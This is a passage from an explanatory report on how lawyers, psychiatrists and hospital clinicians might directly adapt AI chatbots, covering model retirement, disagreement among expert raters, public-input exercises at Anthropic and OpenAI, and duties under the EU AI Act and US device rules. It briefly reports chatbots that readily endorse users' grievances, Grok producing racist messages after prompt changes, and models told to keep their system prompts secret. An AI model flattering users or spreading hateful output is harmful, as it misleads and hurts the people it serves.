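The lawyers decide when to edit their policy, but they don't control when the hosting company retires the model. *AI Assurance* (2026) says that companies retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, and Casey and colleagues have had to move their products to new models about once a year. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of tests whenever the model is replaced or the prompt changes, and after major updates to the documents the model draws on.

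For a service that hosts a hundred groups, each with 200 scenarios and five replies per scenario, each new model requires 100,000 new replies. Generating them would cost $1,300 at list price, and reading them all would take almost 1,700 hours. The groups would also need saved replies from the old model, because they can't generate any for comparison after it shuts down.

Many developers do not prepare for a model's retirement. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied thousands of changes to public code on GitHub that moved software away from retired models. Companies had given between two weeks and a year of notice, but an estimated 82% of the changes came after the shutdown date. Not all of that software had stopped working for users, and reviewers classed only 40% of the late changes as repairs. But only 4.5% of the developers' notes mentioned a set of tests.

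Kim also found that some developers learned of a shutdown only from an error message. Companies email the warning to whoever opened the account, and that may be a contractor who has since left. A charity that misses the warning could find that its chatbot has stopped working, however good the rules it wrote.

Replacing the model is much harder after fine-tuning. The typical model change added 6 lines of code to software that only used prompts and 693 lines to software with a fine-tuned model, although Kim found only 62 changes involving fine-tuned models. An adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so the lawyers would need a new adapter. They could reuse their corrected examples if they had kept them.

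Written instructions may still work well after a change of model. When Casey and colleagues tried their existing prompt on newer models, most gave more correct answers than the old one had. Rewriting the prompt, by hand or with automatic tools, did not clearly improve the results for the model they examined. But their system has the narrow task of answering from documents it receives. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some newer Claude models failed coding tasks that other versions had handled. On one task, the same model passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests an unannounced update as the cause, though ordinary variation between replies could also explain it.

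A good set of tests shortens the work. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to move its prompts to a new model the first time, but a couple of weeks once it had a fixed set of tests and a procedure for using them.

### What runs short on each route

For explicit rules, engineering is the scarcest resource, because somebody has to supply the fields or sensors the rules refer to. Writing rules in advance also takes a lot of expert time.

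For prompts, policies and skills, expert time is a tighter limit than computing. A small organisation can now afford the computing to test every important edit, but its experts can't read thousands of replies each time. A filter requires more engineering at the start, and computing may become the limit if the filter has to check every reply on a busy service.

Adapters need experts to supply good examples, engineers to build the training and the tests on other subjects, and computing, which becomes scarce when many groups use their adapters at once. The total work and computing required are unknown, because the studies measure separate parts of them. Tran and Yu timed their server with random adapters, which is reasonable because speed depends only on an adapter's size and shape. Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to get from an expert's first correction to a tested adapter in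 use, or how many hours experts spend rechecking their rules after a model changes.

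## When experts and affected people disagree

Experts may disagree with each other about the same reply. So far, the lawyers have mostly acted as a group with one opinion, but one might approve a reply that a colleague would never send. A developer who translates their wishes often settles such differences herself, perhaps without noticing them. If the lawyers change the chatbot directly, they need another way to decide whose requirement takes effect.

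### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, measured how far experts agree in mental health, where mistakes can cost lives. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD, and collected replies from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Three psychiatrists rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness, likelihood of harm, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the reply acknowledged the limits of an AI system. The psychiatrists had a detailed description of each score and had practised together for 90 minutes.

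The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the replies:

*V*(replies) / (*V*(replies) + *V*(raters) + *V*(rest)).

*V* is variance, a measure of spread. *V*(raters) is the variance due to some people marking more harshly than others. *V*(rest) covers everything else, such as two people preferring different replies or one person marking inconsistently.

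Suppose Dr Ames scores three replies 5, 4 and 3, and Dr Cruz scores them 3, 2 and 1. They rank the replies in the same order, but Dr Cruz always scores two points lower. The variance is 1 for the replies, 2 for the raters and 0 for the rest, so the intraclass correlation is 1/3. If they had given identical scores, it would have been 1.

The real psychiatrists' results ranged from 0.09 for boundaries to 0.30 for active listening. Researchers commonly treat anything below 0.40 as poor.

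Differences in harshness explain part of this. The most lenient psychiatrist's ratings averaged 4.19 and the strictest's 3.64. On boundaries, the strictest gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that the most lenient psychiatrist gave a 4. A constant difference in harshness would matter less if developers asked psychiatrists to compare replies instead of scoring them, since Dr Ames and Dr Cruz would always pick the same reply. But a psychiatrist who gives almost every reply a 2 has shown hardly any preference among them.

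The coefficient also falls when the replies are similar. If nearly all deserve about a 4, small differences of opinion make up most of the variation. The ratings deviated by about half a point on average, which suggests milder disagreement than a correlation of 0.09 does.

Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, with average deviations of 0.60 and 0.57 points, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. But their figures show as much disagreement about hallucinations as about suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD is only about 0.14 points, though it is probably not due to chance.

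In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists explained what they had looked for. The most lenient first checked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it could not. Another cared most about whether the person would seek help, and failed a safe reply if it was so cold that the person closed the chat. The strictest stressed that advice suited to one culture may be wrong for another. The strictest also gave high marks for boundaries only if the reply said outright that it came from an AI system and not a professional, whereas the most lenient was satisfied if a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

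So the long run of 2s reflects a standard that the psychiatrist could state and defend. The evidence for three complete clinical philosophies is weaker, because each rests on one psychiatrist's account, given after the ratings. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so it is also unclear how often they would have changed their ratings.

One supporting detail is also doubtful. Jafari and colleagues say the strictest psychiatrist saw the most potential for harm, averaging above 4.7 on both harm scales. But they describe 5 as the best score on every scale, so these averages would mean the psychiatrist saw the least potential for harm.

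### What an average can hide

Developers usually average experts' ratings before they train or test a model. This works well when the experts are estimating the same thing, such as a patient's age from an X-ray, because their errors tend to cancel out. It works badly when they are applying different standards. In this invented example, three psychiatrists rate four replies to a user who feels hopeless:

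| Reply | Dr Ames (avoid harm) | Dr Brandt (keep the person talking) | Dr Cruz (be open about being an AI) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a helpline number and ends the conversation | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Asks warmly what has happened | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Explains that it is an AI and not a professional | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Does a little of everything, vaguely | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A model trained on the averages would learn that all four replies are equally good. Yet each psychiatrist thinks one of them is excellent, and none considers any of the first three mediocre. Asking thirty psychiatrists instead of three would make the averages more stable, but they still might not match any one psychiatrist's standard.

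Jafari and colleagues call averaging conflicting ratings a policy choice. Frequent reminders that a chatbot is not a professional may stop people relying on it too much, but may also drive away those who have no other source of help. Whoever combines the ratings decides how much of each harm to accept, even if they don't mean to.

### Studies in which experts agreed more

Other researchers have found much higher agreement on mental health replies. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked two people with clinical training to look for three behaviours in 60 replies to Reddit posts: soothing the user, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the user's own view of what had happened and who was to blame. The pair's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for offering another view, but only 0.40 for endorsing (95% interval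 0.04 to 0.64).

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested VERA-MH, a method for checking how safely chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Six clinicians reviewed 90 simulated conversations, with three reviewing each one. They rated five aspects of each conversation as best practice, less than ideal, potentially very harmful or not relevant. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The psychiatrists' agreement was 0.15 overall on the same measure.

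How the researchers defined the task probably explains some of the difference. Chi and colleagues asked whether a behaviour was present and how strong it was, and people can agree on that without agreeing on whether it is good. The VERA-MH clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items. For example, to get the top rating for confirming a risk, a chatbot had to ask at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts.

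The VERA-MH instructions also settle the question that divided the psychiatrists, whether a chatbot should remind users that it is an AI system. A chatbot that fails to do so gets the middle rating for boundaries, and a clinician who thinks the reminder unnecessary can still apply this rule correctly. Bentley and colleagues developed the instructions using research, clinical guidelines and comments from outsiders, including people who had experienced suicidal thoughts. The argument over values therefore took place before the rating began, so high agreement among the raters doesn't show how they would have resolved it themselves.

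But a detailed form can't be the whole explanation, since the psychiatrists had detailed descriptions too. The VERA-MH clinicians all worked for Spring Health, the company that ran the study, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The conversations they rated also varied more in quality. They judged 31% of the aspects to be best practice and 24% to be potentially very harmful, and it is easier to agree when good and bad examples are far apart. Chi and colleagues deliberately chose replies with a wide range of endorsement. To find out how much the task definition matters, researchers would have to give the same clinicians the same replies with both kinds of form.

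Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would help. They argue that long discussion might make experts conform to the group, and that settling on one answer would require some of them to give up a defensible approach. The VERA-MH result suggests that training and clear rules can make ratings much more consistent, but it doesn't show whether the clinicians changed their minds or just followed the form.

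Even with the form, the three clinicians disagreed on a quarter of the judgments. When two clinicians differed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "potentially very harmful". This may be partly because the worst fault determines the rating, so a clinician who sees one serious omission must give the lowest rating to a conversation that a colleague considers exemplary.

The legal chatbot's owners could get high agreement on whether it asked for a location before stating a deadline. They would get much less on whether it was right to turn away a woman who would not say where she lived. They need to answer the second question before they can write a rule, and high agreement on the first doesn't answer it.

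### What affected people can claim

The woman in hiding is not an expert, but the rule affects her more than it affects the lawyers. Other people may be affected without using the system. If the chatbot tells a tenant that her landlord owes her money, the landlord may face a claim based on advice he never saw. If he uses a program to screen applicants for his next flat, they may never learn of it. *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* (2023), an essay from the research institute Data & Society, gives police technology as an example of systems whose users are often not the people most affected.

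In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that experts should not settle such questions among themselves. He starts from the democratic principle that the people who take part in, use or are affected by an activity should control it. He borrows the term "subpolitics" for political decisions made within a limited group, such as a profession or a standards body. Members of these groups often share methods, standards of evidence and career prospects, and they exclude most of the people who live with the result.

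The case against leaving values to experts rests on the difference between predicting a rule's effects and deciding whether they are acceptable. The lawyers may be able to predict that the strict jurisdiction rule would prevent ten people from relying on the wrong law for every person it turns away, but that doesn't show that the tradeoff is worth making. Legal training makes their estimate more reliable, but it doesn't obviously make their preferences count for more than those of the people turned away.

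The psychiatrists' disagreement gives this argument some support, because similar training did not give them the same priorities. However, part of their dispute may be factual. Researchers could test whether reminders make people close the chat, and the answer might narrow the disagreement.

Defenders of expert authority can respond that untrained people may overlook things a professional has a duty to notice. Chi and colleagues tested this with 94 American adults, about three of whom rated each chatbot reply. By majority view, the adults noticed only 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both trained raters had marked. They also found friend-style replies about as helpful as therapist-style ones, although the friend-style replies endorsed the user's view more often and questioned it less. If people chose a chatbot by such ratings, they could end up with one that readily confirms their grievances.

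This evidence shows that people missed the endorsement, not that they chose it. If a clinician pointed it out, people might object to it or still want it. Chi and colleagues accept that agreeing with a user can be right, for example when someone has treated her unfairly. The participants were also judging replies to strangers, and 30 cases are too few for a precise estimate. The finding is therefore a better reason to inform people before they decide than to exclude them from the decision.

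Professional duties also protect people who have no vote. Tenants might like a chatbot that helps them exaggerate damage in a claim, but a lawyer may not help a client mislead a court. An organisation can respect such duties by fixing some limits before it asks anyone to vote. Affected people may reasonably ask whether a proposed limit is a professional duty or only a habit of the profession.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons answers the worry about ignorance by noting that citizens' bodies can hear expert witnesses. He adds that these bodies need competing experts, since otherwise the experts can capture the process. He also acknowledges that it is hard to say exactly who an activity affects and how much, and that the answer may change quickly. For the legal chatbot, the list could include tenants, landlords, courts and people who will rent a home next year.

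### Ways to settle a disagreement

Sometimes each group can have its own version of the chatbot, so they don't have to agree on one rule. A domestic violence charity could use the mild jurisdiction rule while a law firm uses the strict one. Jafari and colleagues suggest something similar for specialised tools, such as giving more weight to clinicians whose approach suits a crisis line. They also suggest recording each expert's approach beside the ratings, so that developers can see which standard they are training a model to follow.

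Choosing between versions automatically is difficult in a general chatbot, because the next user could be in danger or only curious. If users choose instead, they may not notice what a friendlier version does, as Chi and colleagues found. Separate versions also can't settle a dispute over a shared decision, since the landlord and the applicants he screens can't each apply their own rule to the same application.

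Voting gives a definite result quickly, and Botender's users voted on each task for their bots. But when people vote on rules one at a time, the results can contradict each other even if every voter is consistent. Suppose three lawyers vote on three rules for the chatbot:

| Proposed rule | Ms Reed | Mr Shah | Ms Trent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer users who give no location | Yes | Yes | No | Passes |
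| Include a deadline in every answer | Yes | No | Yes | Passes |
| Never give a deadline without a location | No | Yes | Yes | Passes |

Each lawyer's own set of rules is consistent. Ms Trent, for example, would turn away anyone who doesn't give a location, so all her answers could safely include a deadline. But the three rules that pass can't all be followed when a user gives no location. If nobody notices, the model will follow one of them and break another. People can avoid this by voting on complete policies, or by checking the winning rules for conflicts and voting again.

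In deliberation, people exchange reasons before they decide. Mr Shah might learn that Ms Trent opposes answers without a location because one client missed a court date, and they might find a rule that would have protected that client without turning others away. Deliberation takes much longer than a vote, and a group can still agree for poor reasons. Politeness may have kept PolicyPad's experts from challenging one another, and a tenant may find it even harder to contradict three lawyers.

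If discussion fails, a named person can decide. Bentley and colleagues did this for the one judgment on which their three clinicians all gave different ratings, and used the psychologist's rating. A single decision-maker can choose a coherent standard instead of a compromise that nobody supports, and people know whom to persuade. But everyone then has to live with one person's priorities. Requiring the decision-maker to record the rejected views and the reasons for rejecting them makes it easier for a successor or an affected group to reopen the question.

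An organisation can combine these methods. A tenants' council, for example, could hear from lawyers and discuss the consequences before it votes. When experts disagree about a reply, Jafari and colleagues recommend more cautious behaviour or review by a person. That would be practical if such disagreements are rare, but expensive if they affect most replies.

### Public input at AI companies

Large AI companies have asked the public how models should behave, and two have published detailed accounts. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes an early experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, excluding anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants proposed principles for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's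 proposals.

Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and each principle's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. To make the final list, a principle needed strong support in both groups, not just overall. Suppose one group contains 80% of participants and 95% of them agree with a principle, while only 40% of the other group agree. Overall support is 84%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The lowest score on the final list was about 0.72, so this principle would have been left out.

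This protects a minority from principles it strongly opposes, but it leaves out the most contested questions. When a user raises one of them, the model's response depends on its other principles and the rest of its training. The method is good at finding common ground but could not have settled a dispute like the one among the psychiatrists.

About half of the ideas in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the list they used. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's list showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Its answers to political survey questions were slightly less similar to Americans' answers, whatever the respondents' politics.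 The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion.

The researchers made many decisions that shaped the public's influence on the model. They removed some proposals, merged and reworded others, and chose how many to keep. They left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and had no direct way to measure whether it followed the principles. Participants did not vote on the final list or on whether any product should use it. Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, presents the exercise as a way to explore how democratic processes can influence AI development.

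OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise on the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. Huang and colleagues had recommended giving participants concrete cases like these to judge, based on their own experiment.

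OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, but they agreed less about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. That average could mean that everyone disagreed with a fifth of the rankings, or that a fifth of the people disagreed with nearly all of them. OpenAI also warns that it had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec.

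Researchers and models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. A researcher working by hand inferred from one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They considered risks that participants had not been asked about, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, and acknowledges that it may have misread what they wanted.

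OpenAI focused on preferences that many participants shared and left their disagreements to later research. It accepts that no single default will suit everyone and suggests that future work could define several. OpenAI later said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in this kind of public feedback, but neither that document nor the earlier one commits it to accept the result.

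In both exercises, the company or its researchers kept the final decision. Data & Society warns of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people but gives them only symbolic power. Both companies published the data and admitted the limits, which makes it easier for outsiders to check what happened to the public's views. But participants still had no way to insist on a change that the company rejected, as Botender's users could with their own small bots.

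## Who sets the limits, checks the changes and answers for them

When Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public how their models should behave, they kept the final decision. An organisation that lets its own experts edit a system must likewise decide which changes they may make alone, who checks those changes, and who is responsible if a change harms somebody.

Suppose patients arriving at a hospital's emergency department describe their symptoms to an AI triage assistant, which suggests to a nurse how urgently each needs a doctor. The department's clinicians can edit the assistant's instructions. One of them, Dr Okafor, adds a rule: "If a patient has hit their head, ask whether they take blood thinners. If they do, raise the urgency by one level." The rule is medically sensible because blood thinners make bleeding inside the skull more dangerous.

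### The case for keeping developers

Many patients can't remember what their tablets are called, so Dr Okafor adds another line: "Look up the patient's medicines under the name they give." This would save time, but anyone in the waiting room could type a neighbour's name and learn from the assistant's questions which medicines the neighbour takes. A developer would probably see the problem at once, because checking users' identities is an ordinary part of a developer's job, but medical training doesn't cover it.

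Developers may also know what else the assistant is connected to. For example, another program might read its urgency levels and call in extra staff when more than five patients are waiting at the second-highest level. Dr Okafor's first rule moves more patients into that level, so the program would start calling in staff on quiet evenings, but she would see only that the assistant was asking the right question.

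A developer who reruns the old scenarios could also catch regressions without knowing any medicine. For example, the assistant might stop asking patients with chest pain about their breathing, and Dr Okafor would have little reason to check for that.

A developer is also easier to hold responsible, because a software company signs a contract, keeps a record of each version and carries insurance. If eight clinicians edit the same instructions over a year, the hospital may struggle to work out whose change caused a mistake, especially if two changes combined to cause it.

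### Errors in spreadsheets and prompted software

People who aren't programmers have been writing programs in the form of spreadsheets for decades. In *An Experimental Study of People Creating Spreadsheets* (1987), Brown and Gould asked nine experienced users to build three spreadsheets each. The users were confident in their work, but 44% of the spreadsheets contained errors. In *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* (updated in 2008), Raymond Panko reviewed audits of spreadsheets that organisations were using and found that about nine in ten had at least one error.

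Part of the reason is that spreadsheets contain many formulas. If an author has a 1% chance of getting each formula wrong, a spreadsheet with 200 formulas has an 87% chance of containing a mistake (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Panko also argued that professional programmers make errors at a similar rate before testing their code. They then spend much of a project looking for those errors, which spreadsheet authors seldom do. On this evidence, developers' advantage comes largely from testing, which other people could do more of if they had the tools and the time.

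Language models now let people create whole applications by describing them. In May 2025, the news site Semafor reported that an employee of Replit had scanned 1,645 apps made with Lovable, a competing service that people can use without knowing how to program. In 170 of them, outsiders could access information about the app's users. In February 2026, the security company Wiz reported that it could read and change the database behind Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Moltbook's founder had said that he didn't write any of the code.

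Both faults concerned access to a database, and the creators could easily overlook them because the software appeared to work. The reports show that trying out an app in the ordinary way won't reveal this kind of mistake. Neither report compared non-developers with professional teams, who also leave databases open, so they don't show how much more often non-developers do so.

Dr Okafor is in a safer position than these creators if her editor lets her change only what the assistant asks and recommends. She can't expose the medicines database if developers have given the assistant no way to search it. The evidence therefore supports keeping developers in charge of what the assistant can read and do, but gives much less reason for a developer to rewrite her question about blood thinners.

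### What developers overlook

The case for developers also assumes that they look for harm beyond their own part of the system. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but often thought preventing it was beyond their power or somebody else's job.

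One engineer built a machine translation demonstration from existing components. He knew that translations could be biased, but expected the client who deployed the software to deal with the bias. A technical lead at a company that made virtual reality software for defence customers was glad that programme managers handled the customers, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" of the work.

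Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can work on separately. Each part hides its inner workings so that engineers can use it without studying them. This makes large systems manageable, but it can also keep developers from seeing the interactions that are supposed to justify their role.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes an imaginary hospital with this problem. One company's system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second company's system monitors patients on the ward afterwards and raises the alarm sooner for those the first system rated high-risk. The first company then updates its system with data from more patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people.

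Suppose the first company's update lowers an elderly man's estimated risk from 12% to 8%, and the boundary for high risk is 10%. The new estimate may well be better. But the second company set its alarms using the old estimates, so its system now waits longer before warning a nurse about him, even though its developers haven't changed anything. The ward nurse may be the first to notice that alarms are coming late.

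Developers can be careless with written instructions as well. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) notes that model makers seldom report systematic tests of their own system prompts. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced racist messages, and the company blamed unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt.

The interviews date from 2022 and show how 27 people thought about their work, but don't measure how often they let a fault through. Participants believed they had more control over harm when they worked closer to a system's final use. A developer who works for the hospital and meets its nurses every week might take a broader view than one who builds components for unknown customers. So the hospital needs someone whose job is to look at the connected systems together, and that person may not be the one who wrote the code.

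### Giving experts control within limits

Organisations can use developers' knowledge without sending every change through them. In bounded adaptation, the model's maker fixes some limits, the organisation chooses which options to offer within them, and experts change the rest. For the triage assistant, control might look like this:

| Who decides | What they control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | What the model may do for any customer | It won't help a user make a weapon |
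| Hospital, with its developers | Which records and actions the assistant can reach, and which settings clinicians can edit | It can't open medical records or send a patient home |
| Clinicians | Questions, explanations and urgency rules within those settings | It asks about blood thinners after a head injury |

Some of these limits have to be in ordinary software, because a model usually gives higher-ranking instructions priority but may fail to. If the assistant has no connection to medical records, no instruction can make it open them. A short program could also stop the assistant from lowering an urgency level that a nurse has set.

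How thoroughly changes can be checked also depends on the form of the editor. If clinicians have ten on–off settings, the assistant has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions, and developers could test each one on at least a few scenarios. Nobody could test every instruction that might be typed into a free text box. The settings would be safer but would allow only changes that somebody had thought of in advance, and Dr Okafor's rule might not be among them. A hospital could offer both, with settings that take effect at once and a text box whose contents go through further checks.

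Limits can also stop a clinician from correcting something dangerous. If the hospital has fixed the list of questions, Dr Okafor might be unable to add one about a new drug whose side effects look like a stroke. Someone with authority to change the list has to be available quickly, or clinicians will start working around the assistant.

### Who should set the limits?

The people who set the limits decide how much experts can change. Neumann and colleagues point out that companies already let ordinary users write instructions for customised chatbots. But these rank below the platform's and developer's instructions, which users usually can't read or change. Most companies keep their system prompts confidential, and some tell the model not to reveal them.

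Neumann and colleagues analysed what real system prompts cover, then surveyed 109 users. The users overwhelmingly wanted to know about the prompts, and cared particularly about privacy and freedom from bias. They also wanted some control, but the kind they considered meaningful depended on the behaviour.

Asking for openness in a survey takes no effort, and the answers don't show that users would read a long prompt or set better limits than a company would. Patients are also in a different position from chatbot users. Someone arriving with chest pain is in no state to adjust settings, and a patient who could raise her own urgency would push others back in the queue. Users' wish to know what the instructions contain therefore applies better to a hospital than their wish to control them.

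Companies have some reasons to keep rules secret, such as making safety rules harder to get around. A patient who knew exactly which answers led to the top level could exaggerate to reach it. The hospital could publish what the assistant takes into account and who approved its rules without giving the exact thresholds. Clinicians should see all the limits that apply to their edits, or they can't tell a badly worded rule from a forbidden one.

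No single group knows enough to set every limit. The model's maker sees misuse across thousands of customers but has never worked in this emergency department. The hospital knows its computer systems and legal duties, and the clinicians know which delays are dangerous. Patients have the best claim to be heard on matters that medicine alone can't settle, such as whether the assistant should ask about drug use in a crowded waiting room. A patients' panel could decide that question in advance, so that patients don't have to consider it while in pain.

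### Responsibility under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives most duties to the provider and the deployer of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026), lawyers and engineers applied the Act to a system that helps clinicians decide which patients can leave intensive care. They treated the hospital's management as the deployer and the clinicians as the system's users. Patients had no power under the Act to change how the system worked.

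The strictest duties concern high-risk systems. The Act's Annex III list, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, includes emergency healthcare patient triage systems. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for systems on this list and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The second group includes medical devices, according to the National Law Review, so the later date could matter if the assistant counts as one. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 set both dates. The original date for triage systems was 2 August 2026.

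The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what deployers of high-risk systems must do. The hospital would have to follow the provider's instructions for use and assign people with the right training and authority to oversee the assistant. It would also have to monitor the assistant's operation, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell patients that the assistant helps make decisions about them. If the hospital had reason to think the assistant might be dangerous even when used as instructed, it would have to stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

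These duties belong to the hospital, and editing the urgency rules doesn't make Dr Okafor a deployer. But if the provider's instructions forbid clinicians to edit those rules, her change could put the hospital in breach of Article 26.

A bigger change could make the hospital a provider. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The hospital would then need to have the assistant assessed against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

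A modification of any size is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the intended purpose. Schnurr gives the example of an employer that uses settings supplied by the vendor to adjust how a recruitment system scores candidates. This may change the risks even though nobody has altered the code or training data, and it is unclear whether it counts as substantial. He also says that revising a system prompt could affect compliance if it unlocks new abilities, and suggests that regulators publish examples of changes that are substantial and changes that are not.

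The provider can avoid much of this uncertainty by including clinicians' edits in the first assessment. For example, it might show that the assistant remains accurate when clinicians raise the urgency of any injury by one level. Bounded adaptation would then have a legal basis, because the editor's limits would match the changes the provider had assessed. But a broad assessment costs the provider more, and Schnurr notes that a narrow one leaves more later work to others in the chain.

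If the hospital does become the provider, the original company loses that role for the modified system but must still cooperate, for instance by supplying technical documents, explaining known failures and giving access for testing. However, the company doesn't have to hand over the documents if it has clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A hospital that built a triage assistant from a general chatbot could therefore have all the duties of a provider and little help in meeting them.

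### Planned changes under US medical-device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Since December 2022, the law has allowed it to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying to the FDA again.

Under the FDA's guidance on such plans for AI, finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A plan can allow changes that differ between hospitals. Clinicians can't add to the plan themselves, so this could suit Dr Okafor's department only if the manufacturer had already described the kind of rule she wants and the test it must pass.

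Some software that advises clinicians isn't a medical device under US law, for example if they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. If the triage assistant is a device, and has an authorised plan, the two systems would treat the hospital's changes roughly as follows:

| Clinicians' change | Under the EU AI Act | Under US device rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a question in a way the provider has assessed | The hospital remains a deployer | Allowed if it is in the plan and passes the plan's tests |
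| Adding the rule on blood thinners, which nobody foresaw | May be substantial if it affects accuracy or other requirements | Outside the plan, so the manufacturer must work out whether it needs a new application |
| Using an assistant assessed only for adults to triage children | Probably a new intended purpose, which would make the hospital a provider | Probably needs a new application |
| Turning a general chatbot into a triage assistant | The hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system | No plan covers it, and the result may be a new device |

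Dr Okafor's rule, in the second row, is small, medically sound and the sort of improvement that direct adaptation is meant to allow, yet the hospital might need a lawyer to determine whether she can add it. The hospital could ask the provider to include such rules in its next assessment or plan, but she would have to wait. Neither set of rules settles who compensates a patient who is harmed, which depends on other law.

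### Checking a change before release

Even when the law lets clinicians make a change themselves, the hospital needs to check whether the change is safe. It could use any of four arrangements, each of which would catch different faults in the triage assistant.

| Arrangement | Who or what approves the change | What it would probably catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert sign-off | A second clinician | An urgency level that is medically wrong | The search that reveals a neighbour's medicines |
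| Technical review | A developer | The search that reveals a neighbour's medicines | An urgency level that is medically wrong |
| Automatic gate | A set of stored scenarios with a pass mark | Missing questions about chest pain | Any problem that the scenarios don't cover |
| Staged release | Staff who watch the results for a few patients | Extra staff called in on quiet evenings | Harm to rare kinds of patient |

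*The Expert Validation Framework*, by Gren and Dobslaw, gives experts the most authority. Experts define what the system should do and where it must hold back. In a personnel department, for example, they might forbid some correct answers unless the system also tells the employee to consult a specialist. They then maintain the documents the system relies on, test its replies, and monitor it after release. Every problem they find becomes a new test. Technical staff build the system but can't overrule the experts in their field.

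That last rule would prevent a developer from quietly dropping Dr Okafor's question because it made the conversation too long. The rule covers only matters within the experts' field, though, so the hospital would still have to say who can stop a release because of a security fault.

The framework also depends on experts who can manage collections of tests and track versions. Gren and Dobslaw acknowledge that such people are hard to find, and propose that organisations recruit for these skills and that developers build no-code tools. They report some lessons from early tests, including that tidying up a personnel department's documents made answers more accurate. But they give no measurements and no comparison with a developer-controlled system, and they say the framework needs further assessment. The proposal is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that it produces safer systems.

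Technical review of every edit would bring back the delays that direct adaptation is meant to avoid. The hospital could limit this review to changes that affect what the assistant can read, send or do. A new question about blood thinners could then go ahead without a developer, but the search for medicines would still need one. Somebody has to write the software that separates these two kinds of change, and it should send doubtful cases to a person.

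An automatic gate is fast enough to run on every edit, but the hospital has to choose the pass mark. For the most dangerous conditions, such as strokes, a single failure should block the release.

Staged release uses real patients, so it can reveal problems that nobody wrote a scenario for, but it is slow to reveal rare ones. If 200 patients arrive each day and one in a hundred has hit their head while taking blood thinners, a week's trial on a tenth of patients would include only one or two people to whom Dr Okafor's rule applies. Running the new version silently on everyone for the same week would give the hospital about 14 such cases. Nurses would still see only the old version's advice, and clinicians could compare the two sets of advice afterwards.

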